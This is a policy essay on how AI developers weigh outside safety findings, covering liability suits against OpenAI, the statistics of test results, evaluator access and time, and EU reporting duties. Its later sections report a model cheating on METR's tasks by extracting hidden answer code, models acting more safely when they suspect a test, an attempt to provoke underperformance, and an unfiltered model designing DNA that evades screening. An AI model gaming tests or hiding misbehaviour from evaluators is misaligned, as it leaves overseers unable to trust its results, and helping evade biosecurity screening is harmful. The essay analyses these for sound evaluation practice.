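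OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies are Delaware corporations, so their directors have some reason to make sure serious outside findings reach them. But a plaintiff suing them has to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving a mistake. A board that read the laboratory's report, discussed it for an hour and wrongly approved the launch would almost certainly not be liable. Delaware judges are also more willing to blame directors for ignoring breaches of the law than for taking bad business risks. California's SB 53 may matter because a developer that breaks its own published safety framework now also breaks the law.

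Any money shareholders win in such a case goes to the company, not to the people its product injured. Shareholders who expect to profit from a fast launch also may not want to sue over it.

### When a claim to weigh outside findings could deceive

Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing policy, a company deceives consumers if its claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

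If a developer advertised a homework chatbot to schools with the words "we resolve every serious finding from independent testers before launch" while three such findings about self-harm were unresolved, the claim would be false, and a school would surely care. A system card that named five testers but left out the one who had advised against release could also mislead, even if every sentence in it was true. But deception law, like SB 53, gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, and a developer that never mentions outside testing has made no claim about it.

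An older case suggests how the FTC might treat an ignored warning. In 2014 it settled charges against Fandango, which sells cinema tickets, over a security flaw in the company's app. According to the FTC, a researcher had reported the flaw through the customer service page, where an automated system responded to the word "password" with instructions for resetting one. The FTC alleged that Fandango had deceived customers by claiming to provide reasonable security, and that its failures included the lack of a proper process for handling outside reports. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

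The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts. In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It may also ask METR, an evaluator, for information, although the source is Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting. With METR's files, investigators could compare what it found with what the companies told their customers.

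Keith (2026) points out in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that when the FTC confirmed the inquiry, it did not say whether it had found any violation. The agency has not said publicly that it is examining claims about outside testing.

On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, and OpenAI replied by pointing to its parental controls and other protections (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). Florida had already sued in June. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety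 warnings (McLaughlin, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations are true.

### Lawsuits over ignored warnings

The clearest case about an outside warning is a woman's suit against OpenAI, filed anonymously in San Francisco in April 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former partner's delusions and helped him write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. According to Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*, she also alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons" and that the company restored it after a human review. She reported him to OpenAI in November 2025, and the company allegedly called her report serious, promised to look into it and never wrote to her again.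 In January 2026, police arrested him on charges that included bomb threats.

A woman's lawsuit against OpenAI includes claims of negligence, design defect and failure to warn, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the ex-partner's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. That emergency order didn't decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

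Another plaintiff, Paul Hebert, alleges that OpenAI failed to respond to four notifications about suicide that it received in 2025, according to Tech Observer (2026). He filed in May and asked to join a group of cases about psychological harm that a San Francisco judge had coordinated in February. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), the judge put the original 12 cases on hold until they had a trial judge. The judge did not rule on whether the claims were sound.

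The largest group of suits concerns a warning from inside OpenAI. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The complaints allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for planning gun violence eight months earlier, that its safety staff had recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled them. OpenAI closed the account, and she opened another. Sam Altman has apologised for the failure to report her, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) notes. But OpenAI denies that its head of global affairs took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

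Victims' families filed seven cases in April, and 30 more people sued in September. OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the first seven, arguing that British Columbia was the better place to hear them, and it had filed dozens of such motions by mid-September (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province, which is also suing, replied that the shooter's chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are in the United States (Capriel 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). On 3 December the judge ordered OpenAI to make the chat logs public with narrow redactions (CityNews 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*), but her ruling did not address whether the company was at fault.

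OpenAI also disputes that the law allows such claims at all. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law doesn't recognise them. If courts agree, even a specific warning will matter little.

The alleged warnings in the San Francisco and Tumbler Ridge cases were about particular users. An evaluator's pre-launch report on a model raises a somewhat different question, because the future victims are unknown and the developer has to decide on access for all users at once.

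### The incentive not to look

The main objection to relying on the courts, and a serious one, is that a company might prefer not to receive warnings if they make it easier to sue. Suppose a model has a flaw that will cause $10 million of injuries unless somebody fixes it, and the developer must decide whether to commission a test that would find the flaw.

| What the developer does | Expected cost to the developer |
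|---|---|
| Doesn't test, with a 40% chance of having to pay compensation | $4 million |
| Tests and ignores the result, with an 80% chance of paying compensation plus $20 million in punitive damages | $24 million |
| Tests and makes a cheap fix | $3 million |
| Tests and delays the launch to make an expensive fix | $6 million |

With these invented figures, the developer does best by testing and fixing the problem if the fix is cheap. If the fix requires a costly delay, the developer does best by not testing, even though spending $6 million on the delay would prevent $10 million of injuries. The incentive not to test is therefore strongest where an outside finding would have made the most difference.

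The objection applies mainly to tests that a developer commissions. A developer can't stop a hospital or a stalking victim from writing to it, and a court is unlikely to accept as an excuse that nobody opened the letter. In some areas of American law, a person who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it.

One reply to the objection is that companies are liable for what they should have known. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers, which would have picked up the forecasts. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still found the owners at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. The case fits this dispute well because the owners were liable for having no means of receiving a warning. A developer that refuses all outside testing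 could be in a similar position.

This reply works best where everyone knows which test to run. A jury can easily see that a tug needs a radio, but it would struggle to decide whether a reasonable developer in 2026 would have tested 24 languages or 10. Even if the jury decides correctly, the developer that didn't look will usually escape punitive damages, so it still pays less than the one that looked and did nothing.

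Another reply is to give a safe harbour, or partial legal protection, to developers that seek outside evidence. This is separate from protecting independent researchers who report flaws. The law could, for example, rule out punitive damages for a developer that commissioned an independent test and answered the findings in good faith. The protection has to depend on the response as well as the test. Otherwise a company could buy a report, ignore it and be better off than before. The safe harbour would need rules on what counts as an adequate answer, so its supporters would be accepting much of the duty to answer that they hoped to avoid.

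Courts already limit the use of later fixes as proof of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the patient couldn't use a repair made after her injury to prove that the developer had been negligent. Without this rule, a company might leave a dangerous fault alone because fixing it could look like an admission. The EU's Directive has a milder version, under which a product isn't defective merely because a better one, or an update, came later. But neither rule keeps the laboratory's original report out of court. Both make it safer to fix a fault after somebody has been hurt, but they offer little protection to a developer deciding whether to look for one beforehand.

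### Proving the cause of a catastrophe

The patient can point to the letter that harmed her, but if somebody uses a model to help grow a virus, investigators may never learn which model it was. Even if they do, the developer can argue that the attacker would have got the same help from a textbook or a competitor's model. Similarly, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may have to show that the police would have prevented the shooting if OpenAI had called them eight months earlier.

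The law can ease some of these difficulties. The EU's Directive doesn't let a manufacturer reduce its liability because a third party contributed to the damage. According to Kierans and colleagues, nuclear operators are liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Applied to AI, that rule would help when a developer had ignored a warning about its filters, but it would not help anyone identify the model.

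Damages also stop deterring further harm once they exceed what a developer can pay. If courts awarded $10 million for each death in an attack, a developer that could pay only $50 billion would lose the same amount whether 5,000 people died or 5 million, so fear of being sued would give it no reason to prevent the extra deaths. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 similarly caps what American nuclear operators owe after an accident, which makes quick compensation easier but doesn't reduce the danger.

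The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would award punitive damages large enough to reflect that catastrophe. Developers would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk while they still had the money. But courts would have to estimate how close the catastrophe had come, and American law would probably have to change, since it normally reserves punitive damages for conduct much worse than carelessness.

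Courts can also act before harm occurs, as the judge did in the stalking case within about a week of the suit. But the woman who sued knew who was threatening her and which account he used. The people who would die in an epidemic next year have no such evidence to take to a judge, even if an evaluator has already given it to the developer.

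## How much a test result can prove

The case for each of the four views depends on how often outside findings are right. Frequent false alarms would weaken the case for a power to halt releases and strengthen the case for letting companies decide for themselves. When testers examine a model by agreement with its developer, part of the answer can be calculated, and most of the rest depends on the conditions in which they work.

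### Finding a fault and failing to find one

If a red-teamer gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, that one transcript shows the model can do it, however often it refused other people. The developer may reply that the instructions wouldn't work, or that the tester used a version without the public model's filters, but it can't claim that the failure is impossible.

A search that finds no failures proves much less. Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and the model refuses them all. A model that complied 1% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing that test, and if it received 100,000 such requests a day, it would comply with about 1,000 of them. The calculation assumes that attackers will try the same sorts of request as the tester, but a determined attacker has no reason to do so. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the absence of observed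 failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Neither result measures the rate of harm in actual use. The crisis-line charity's chatbot failed in 9 of 50 long conversations, or 18%, but the charity wrote those conversations. If 1 real conversation in 1,000 resembles them, the fault will appear in about 18 of every 100,000, and nobody can tell from the test how many of those users would otherwise have found help. Estimating the rate of harm requires reports from actual use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the settings tested.

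A June 2026 finding by SecureBio showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a dangerous ability, but not that a customer could use it. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio asked the model to design sequences that would get past the screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a "railfree" version, with no filters or trained refusals, beat one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task. The method was also already known and would be inconvenient for a malicious person to carry out.

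### What one alarm does to the odds

In an invented example, 5% of new models have a serious flaw, and a test flags 60% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the flaw, and the test flags 30 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound models. Only 30 of the 125 flagged models have the flaw, so a positive result raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 24%. A negative result lowers the chance from 5% to about 2.3%, because 20 of the 875 models that pass have the flaw.

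| Results so far | Flawed models | Sound models | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One negative | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| One positive | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Two positives from independent tests | 18 | 9.5 | 65% |
| Two positives from the same method | 28.5 | 76 | 27% |
| One positive and one negative from independent tests | 12 | 85.5 | 12% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of a flaw start at 1 to 19. A flawed model is six times as likely as a sound one to test positive (60% against 10%), so a positive result multiplies the odds by six, making them 6 to 19. A second independent positive multiplies them by six again, making them 36 to 19, or a probability of about 65%.

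One transcript can prove that a failure is possible, because it shows that a particular version of the model produced a particular answer. But a tester who concludes from it that the planned release has a serious flaw may be raising a false alarm. For example, an automatic grader might have mislabeled textbook biology as secret knowledge, or the filters on the released version might block the answer.

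A positive result from the same method adds much less because it can repeat the same mistake. A grader that confuses textbook biology with secret knowledge will probably do so again. If a repeat finds 95% of the real flaws again but also reproduces 80% of the false alarms, as in the table, the chance that the flaw is real rises only from 24% to 27%. A repeat is still worth doing, since it can expose a clerical error or a fluke. But to reach 65%, the second tester needs different questions and a different way of marking the answers, so that its mistakes are unrelated to the first tester's. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop AI, recognises that outsiders can both confirm developers' claims and add "methodological independence".

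With a 24% chance of being right, the finding is probably wrong, but a developer could still be reckless to ignore it. In the earlier example of a $50 billion disaster, a month's delay was worthwhile if it had more than a 1% chance of preventing the damage. Here, the delay would be worthwhile if it prevented a disaster in more than about 1 in 24 of the cases where the flaw is real.

The starting figure of 5% matters as much as the test. If it were 1%, the same positive result would raise the chance to only about 6%, and if it were 20%, to 60%. A developer knows a lot about its model that might justify a low starting figure, so it can reasonably be less alarmed than the tester by the same result. But it can also pick a low figure after seeing a result it dislikes. One protection is to have it write down its estimate before the test begins. Error rates are harder to establish. Measuring a test's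 false alarms would require running it on models already known to be sound, and for rare and dangerous abilities there may be no such models.

### Time and access

Poor working conditions mostly reduce the share of flaws that a test catches. If a rushed version of the test caught 20% of flaws instead of 60%, with as many false alarms as before, a negative result would lower the chance of a flaw only from 5% to about 4.5%. The public would learn almost nothing if the developer announced that an outside laboratory had found no flaws.

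Evaluators are often rushed. OpenAI gave SecureBio four days with Astra instead of the agreed five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The paper argues that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They rely on existing tests and basic prompts because they have no time to design new methods or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons.

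How much a test can prove also depends on the evaluators' access to the model. With "black-box" access, they send the model questions and read its answers. With "grey-box" access, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer, an evaluator with black-box access might ask the question thousands of times without seeing that answer, but one with grey-box access could read the probability directly. With "white-box" access, evaluators can see and alter everything inside the model.

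Charnock and colleagues combine model access with information and time to define three levels:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question versions with and without safeguards, and read the model's reasoning | Its standing instructions, topics in its training data, and how well the safeguards perform | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
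| AL2 | Also retrain it on their own data and see word probabilities | Also how the developer ran its own tests, and the settings the model will use | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

AL1 and AL2 give evaluators at least 20 business days, and AL3 gives them more. Charnock and colleagues read the EU's Code of Practice as making AL1 the minimum for signatories, although they admit that the Code is open to other readings. They think developers could offer AL2 now. When they wrote, in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

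More access would reduce false alarms as well as missed flaws, because evaluators could rerun surprising tests and would know more about what they were testing. But evaluators who can see a model's word probabilities can sometimes work out its size and design, and a malicious one could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the model on the developer's own servers, with accounts that expire and logs of what each user did. Their case for deeper access rests largely on experiments with models that anyone can download, so it is less certain how many more flaws evaluators would find in a commercial model.

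An agreement also has to protect evaluators' access when the results look bad. In their separate proposal for embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues want contracts to specify access rights so that a developer can't cut evaluators off mid-review or stop them from following up a worrying result.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A model may fail a task because the evaluator gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Evaluators call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation". It matters most for long tasks, where the result depends heavily on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites simulated cyberattacks run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute raised the amount of text a model could process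 from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million.

An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported a much weaker attacker. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound if more effort would still raise it. But a test that gives the model a budget no real criminal could afford will overstate the danger, so the evaluator should say what kind of attacker the test represents.

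### Models that recognise a test

A good test result also proves less if the model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. *SayDo* (2026) put models in charge of simulated robots and gave them hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If this pattern holds generally, simulations will make models look safer than they are.

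The evidence that suspicion causes the better behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments in which changing a model's awareness of a test changed its behaviour, but the direction of the change varied between models. In another experiment, researchers inserted or removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning of downloadable models, and the answers changed little or not at all. Suspicion can even lead to failure. In one *SayDo* episode, a model noted that refusing might be the correct answer, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

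Apollo Research tried to provoke GPT-5.5 into underperforming by letting it know that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, which is reassuring, but in 52% of those samples Apollo found at least moderate signs that it suspected a test. The researchers could see these signs only because OpenAI had let them read the model's reasoning, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

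*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers who know a model behaves differently under test should narrow their safety claims, whatever causes the difference. They could still say that the model refused dangerous requests in a particular set of tests. They would need other evidence, such as monitoring after release, to say that it will refuse such requests from customers.

### Testing a model that is still changing

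Developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. SecureBio had several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and based its main results on the one OpenAI described as representative of the launch version. Charnock and colleagues note that the longer a test takes, the more likely its results are to be out of date by launch.

The developer could reduce the conflict by giving evaluators an early version for the slow work of designing tests, then a few days with the final version to repeat the most important ones. If it can't wait that long, it should at least tell them what it changed. A new filter could make an old finding irrelevant, but a change to the model's tone probably wouldn't.

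### What evaluators' standards require

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It calls for evaluators to have enough technical access to assess whatever they are testing, and to answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model close to the planned release and another without safeguards. It chooses its own methods, never accepts funding that depends on the results, and says in its report if it had too little access. As in the proposal for embedded assessors, a developer can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private. If a model does much better on the questions outsiders have seen than on the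 private ones, it may have learned the answers in training.

SecureBio had four days with Astra instead of 20, despite AEF-1. Readers can use AEF-1 as a benchmark for judging how little those four days could show, but the developer still controls the timetable.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published advice for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper recommends deciding in advance exactly what a test should measure, and checking automatic marking against human judgement on a sample of answers. But it doesn't cover red-teaming, the interpretation of results, or tests of how a model tends to behave, so it offers little help with many of the findings that developers and outsiders are likely to dispute.

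*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers report about chemical and biological tests, including how the results informed their decisions. In August 2026 the American standards agency NIST (2026) invited businesses that have to act on evaluation reports, among others, to comment on a draft evaluation framework.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

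Even with good access, an evaluator has to decide what counts as success. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

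| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The model's attempts are the same in all three rows. Under the usual scoring rule, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, the model could handle tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

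Each rule suits a somewhat different question. Someone who wants to use the model for programming should count cheating as failure, because stolen answers are useless for real work. But the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, so that rule can understate its ability. Leaving out the cheating is less neutral than it sounds, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. If the worry is that a model will break rules to reach a goal, successfully stealing the answers is evidence of a dangerous skill, although 270 hours is a poor measure of that skill.

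METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion rested on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than a reader might assume from the words "external evaluation".

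METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected similar incidents internally and disclosed them. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. This reasoning is plausible, but it means that neither more cheating nor less would be clearly good news. METR says that settling the matter would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

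Scoring choices can also make a large difference in less extreme cases. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 once human reviewers threw out successes that came from exploiting the test. A developer that received only the higher figure might add safeguards it didn't need, and one that received only the lower figure wouldn't learn how often the model had exploited the test.

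### How to weigh a finding

SecureBio's result on DNA screening has good reproducibility, since the version without safeguards succeeded on most attempts. SecureBio can't publish every detail of a method for evading the screening, but a second qualified laboratory could repeat the test confidentially. A developer shouldn't dismiss a finding just because nobody has repeated the test yet, especially if the developer controls the access needed to repeat it.

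The more severe the possible harm, the less sure the developer needs to be before it acts. Dangerous DNA could contribute to an epidemic, so even a modest chance that the finding is right warrants a response. The method's inconvenience reduces the danger somewhat but may not deter a patient attacker.

How much the finding matters depends on the planned release. The launch version refused the task, so the ability matters mainly if users can get past the safeguards. After the release, SecureBio found in another test that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse over 90%, which makes the original finding more worrying. But OpenAI had at first released the model only to a limited group of trusted organisations. The results are a better argument for strengthening the filters before wider release than for withdrawing the model from that group.

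An evaluator's independence depends on more than who pays for the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) suggests asking who controls the computing power and access to the model, and whether evaluators can publish, repeat and continue their work. SecureBio chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's abilities. METR evaluated the same model under a confidentiality agreement that would have let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

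A good report also states its limits. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to explain what a test is for and whether it represents ordinary users, experts or malicious users. A developer should give a report more weight when its evaluators admit that four days were too few, because the admission shows what the result can support. If developers use such admissions as an excuse to ignore findings, evaluators will have a reason to leave the limits out of their reports.

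Scoring these criteria and adding up the scores would be a mistake. A perfectly reproducible finding about a feature the developer has dropped shouldn't affect the release, while a weakly supported finding about a possible epidemic might justify an urgent retest.

### When evaluators disagree

Suppose one laboratory reports a serious flaw and another, using an independent method, finds nothing. With the error rates in the invented example, the chance of a flaw is still about 12%, more than twice the original 5%, because these tests miss real flaws more often than they raise false alarms. If a developer responds to a warning by commissioning another test and it finds nothing, that one result weakens the warning but doesn't refute it.

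When one laboratory finds a failure and a second doesn't, they should first check whether they tested the same thing. One may have had the version without safeguards, or allowed the model ten times as many attempts. If so, both results can be right, and the developer has to decide which test better reflects how people will use the model. If the tests were the same, the laboratories can exchange transcripts and run each other's tests on the same version. If the second laboratory can then reproduce the failure, its earlier unsuccessful search is only weak evidence against it. If it can't, the first should look for a fault in its marking or equipment.

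When evaluators agree on what a model did but disagree on how to score it, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, more testing may not help. They can report each score with the reasoning behind it, rather than an average that matches neither interpretation. The developer can then check whether all the scores would lead to the same decision. If a score of 270 hours would require tighter controls but a score of 11 hours would not, the developer has to explain which score fits the risk it is deciding about.

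Some disagreements will last until launch day. The developer can then hold back only the disputed feature while a third laboratory tests it. The developer has a stronger reason to delay the whole release if people will be able to download the model, since it can't withdraw copies they have downloaded.

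## Evidence from deployers, independent researchers and people affected

An evaluator under contract works on the developer's timetable and usually tests a version the developer has picked. People without such a contract have more freedom. A hospital sees how a model handles real patients' letters, a university researcher can look for a fault the developer never asked about, and a user may report a harm nobody was testing for. But their evidence often reaches the developer late or incomplete, if at all.

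### What a contracted test leaves out

A deployer can count failures in ordinary use. If a hospital checks 500 of its discharge letters that contain an abbreviated drug name and finds that 30 lack the dose, the error rate for such letters is about 6%, and the hospital doesn't have to guess how closely a test resembles real work. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hospital system could collect clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, which writes up doctors' appointments, along with the scribe's text and the clinicians' edits. The edits are useful because a busy doctor will usually correct a mistake without reporting it.

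Deployers also have a stake in the model. A hospital may not want the developer to restrict a tool that saves its doctors an hour a day, and a start-up whose whole product runs on one model may fear losing access if it complains. Knowing these interests helps the developer judge a deployer's report. If a hospital asks for tighter limits on a tool it likes, the developer has good reason to believe it, because those limits would inconvenience the hospital. A request to remove a filter needs more checking, although it may well be justified, for example when a poisons unit can't get answers about poisons.

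Independent researchers choose their own questions. Bommasani and colleagues argue that these researchers number in the thousands, far more than any company could employ, and that they have more varied backgrounds and no commercial ties to the developer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outsiders testing released models have found, for example, weaknesses involving languages with little training text. Their main handicap is limited access. When a chatbot declines a request, a researcher often can't tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the question or the website cut off the answer. If a filter blocked it, that protection will last only as long as the developer keeps the filter.

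Users can report harms that testers didn't think to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and people complained online that it was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was well suited to social media because it affected almost everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A fault that harms a few hundred people and doesn't produce striking screenshots might never come to light this way.

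The number of complaints also doesn't show how common a problem is unless we know how many people used the system. Suppose 200 people complain in a month that a chatbot told them to stop taking a medicine. If 2 million people asked it about medicines, that is 1 complaint per 10,000 people, and if 20,000 did, it is 1 per 100. If only 1 in 20 of the people who get this advice complains, the true rates are 1 in 500 and 1 in 5. A rate of 1 in 500 might call for a warning, and a rate of 1 in 5 for switching the feature off. Usually only the developer knows how many people asked, so a developer that dismisses complaints as anecdotes should publish that number.

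A sudden change in complaints can be informative even when the total is unknown. If complaints rise from 5 a week to 200 just after an update, while use is steady and no news story has prompted people to write in, the update is the most likely cause.

### From a missing dose to a changed condition

Suppose a hospital pharmacist notices that a discharge letter omits the dose of a blood thinner. The easiest thing to do is type it in, but if she does only that, the patient is safe and the developer learns nothing. If she also reports the omission, the hospital's safety team might check other letters and find 30 missing doses in 500 that abbreviate drug names, and 4 in 2,000 that spell them out.

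The hospital bought the tool from a software company that built it on the developer's model, so the hospital reports the errors to that company. The company adds an instruction to expand abbreviations first, the errors become rare, and it closes the case. That may be a good fix for one product, but the fault remains for every other company that builds medical software on the same model.

If the software company does pass the report on, the developer may not be able to reproduce the problem. The hospital can't simply send it real patients' letters, but it can get round the privacy problem by writing 200 invented letters with the same abbreviations. The report may also leave out which version of the model was running. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*. Developers told them they need to know the model, the version,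 and how and where the user reached it, but most of the forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

Someone at the developer must then treat the report as more than a customer service matter. The person who reads the inbox can log a bug but probably can't change the deployment conditions. Missing doses also don't look much like the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover, so it may be unclear who should decide. A report could sit in a queue for months without anyone choosing to ignore it.

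If all goes well, an engineer runs the invented letters through the model, finds 11 missing doses and takes the result to the manager responsible for usage rules. The developer then requires customers to have a person check every medication list the model produces. It tells its other healthcare customers why and starts work on a fix. It also writes back to ask the hospital to repeat the count once the fix is in place, because only the hospital can test it on real letters.

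### Reporting duties in the EU

The AI Act will require deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or score people for credit, to share some evidence with providers. Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor the system and inform its provider where relevant. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must promptly tell the provider or distributor and the national authority, and stop using the system. After a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

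The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The postponement took effect in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The duty to stop using a risky system is sensible, but it gives deployers a reason not to look closely for risks, since a hospital that reports one loses the tool the same day. The "provider" in Article 26(5) is whoever supplies the high-risk system, often a software company rather than the developer of the model inside it. A hospital could therefore do everything the law requires without the developer hearing about the fault.

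Article 89 lets a "downstream provider", a business that builds a general-purpose model into its own system, bypass the model's developer and complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the Act. The complaint must set out the facts, name the provisions involved and explain why the business thinks the developer infringed them. For example, the software company could complain that the developer had withheld documentation the Act entitles the company to. But a missing dose isn't in itself an infringement, and a hospital that only uses the finished product has no right to complain under this article.

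Developers that signed the Code of Practice must also look for evidence, though only about systemic risk. Under Measure 3.5, they monitor their models after release and consider example methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and frequent conversations with the people affected, but they needn't adopt any particular one. Measure 9.1, on serious incidents, adds police and media reports, social media posts and research papers. It also has developers tell deployers, users and others about direct channels for reporting incidents, "if available".

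Once a developer knows that its model was involved in a serious incident, Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for telling the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

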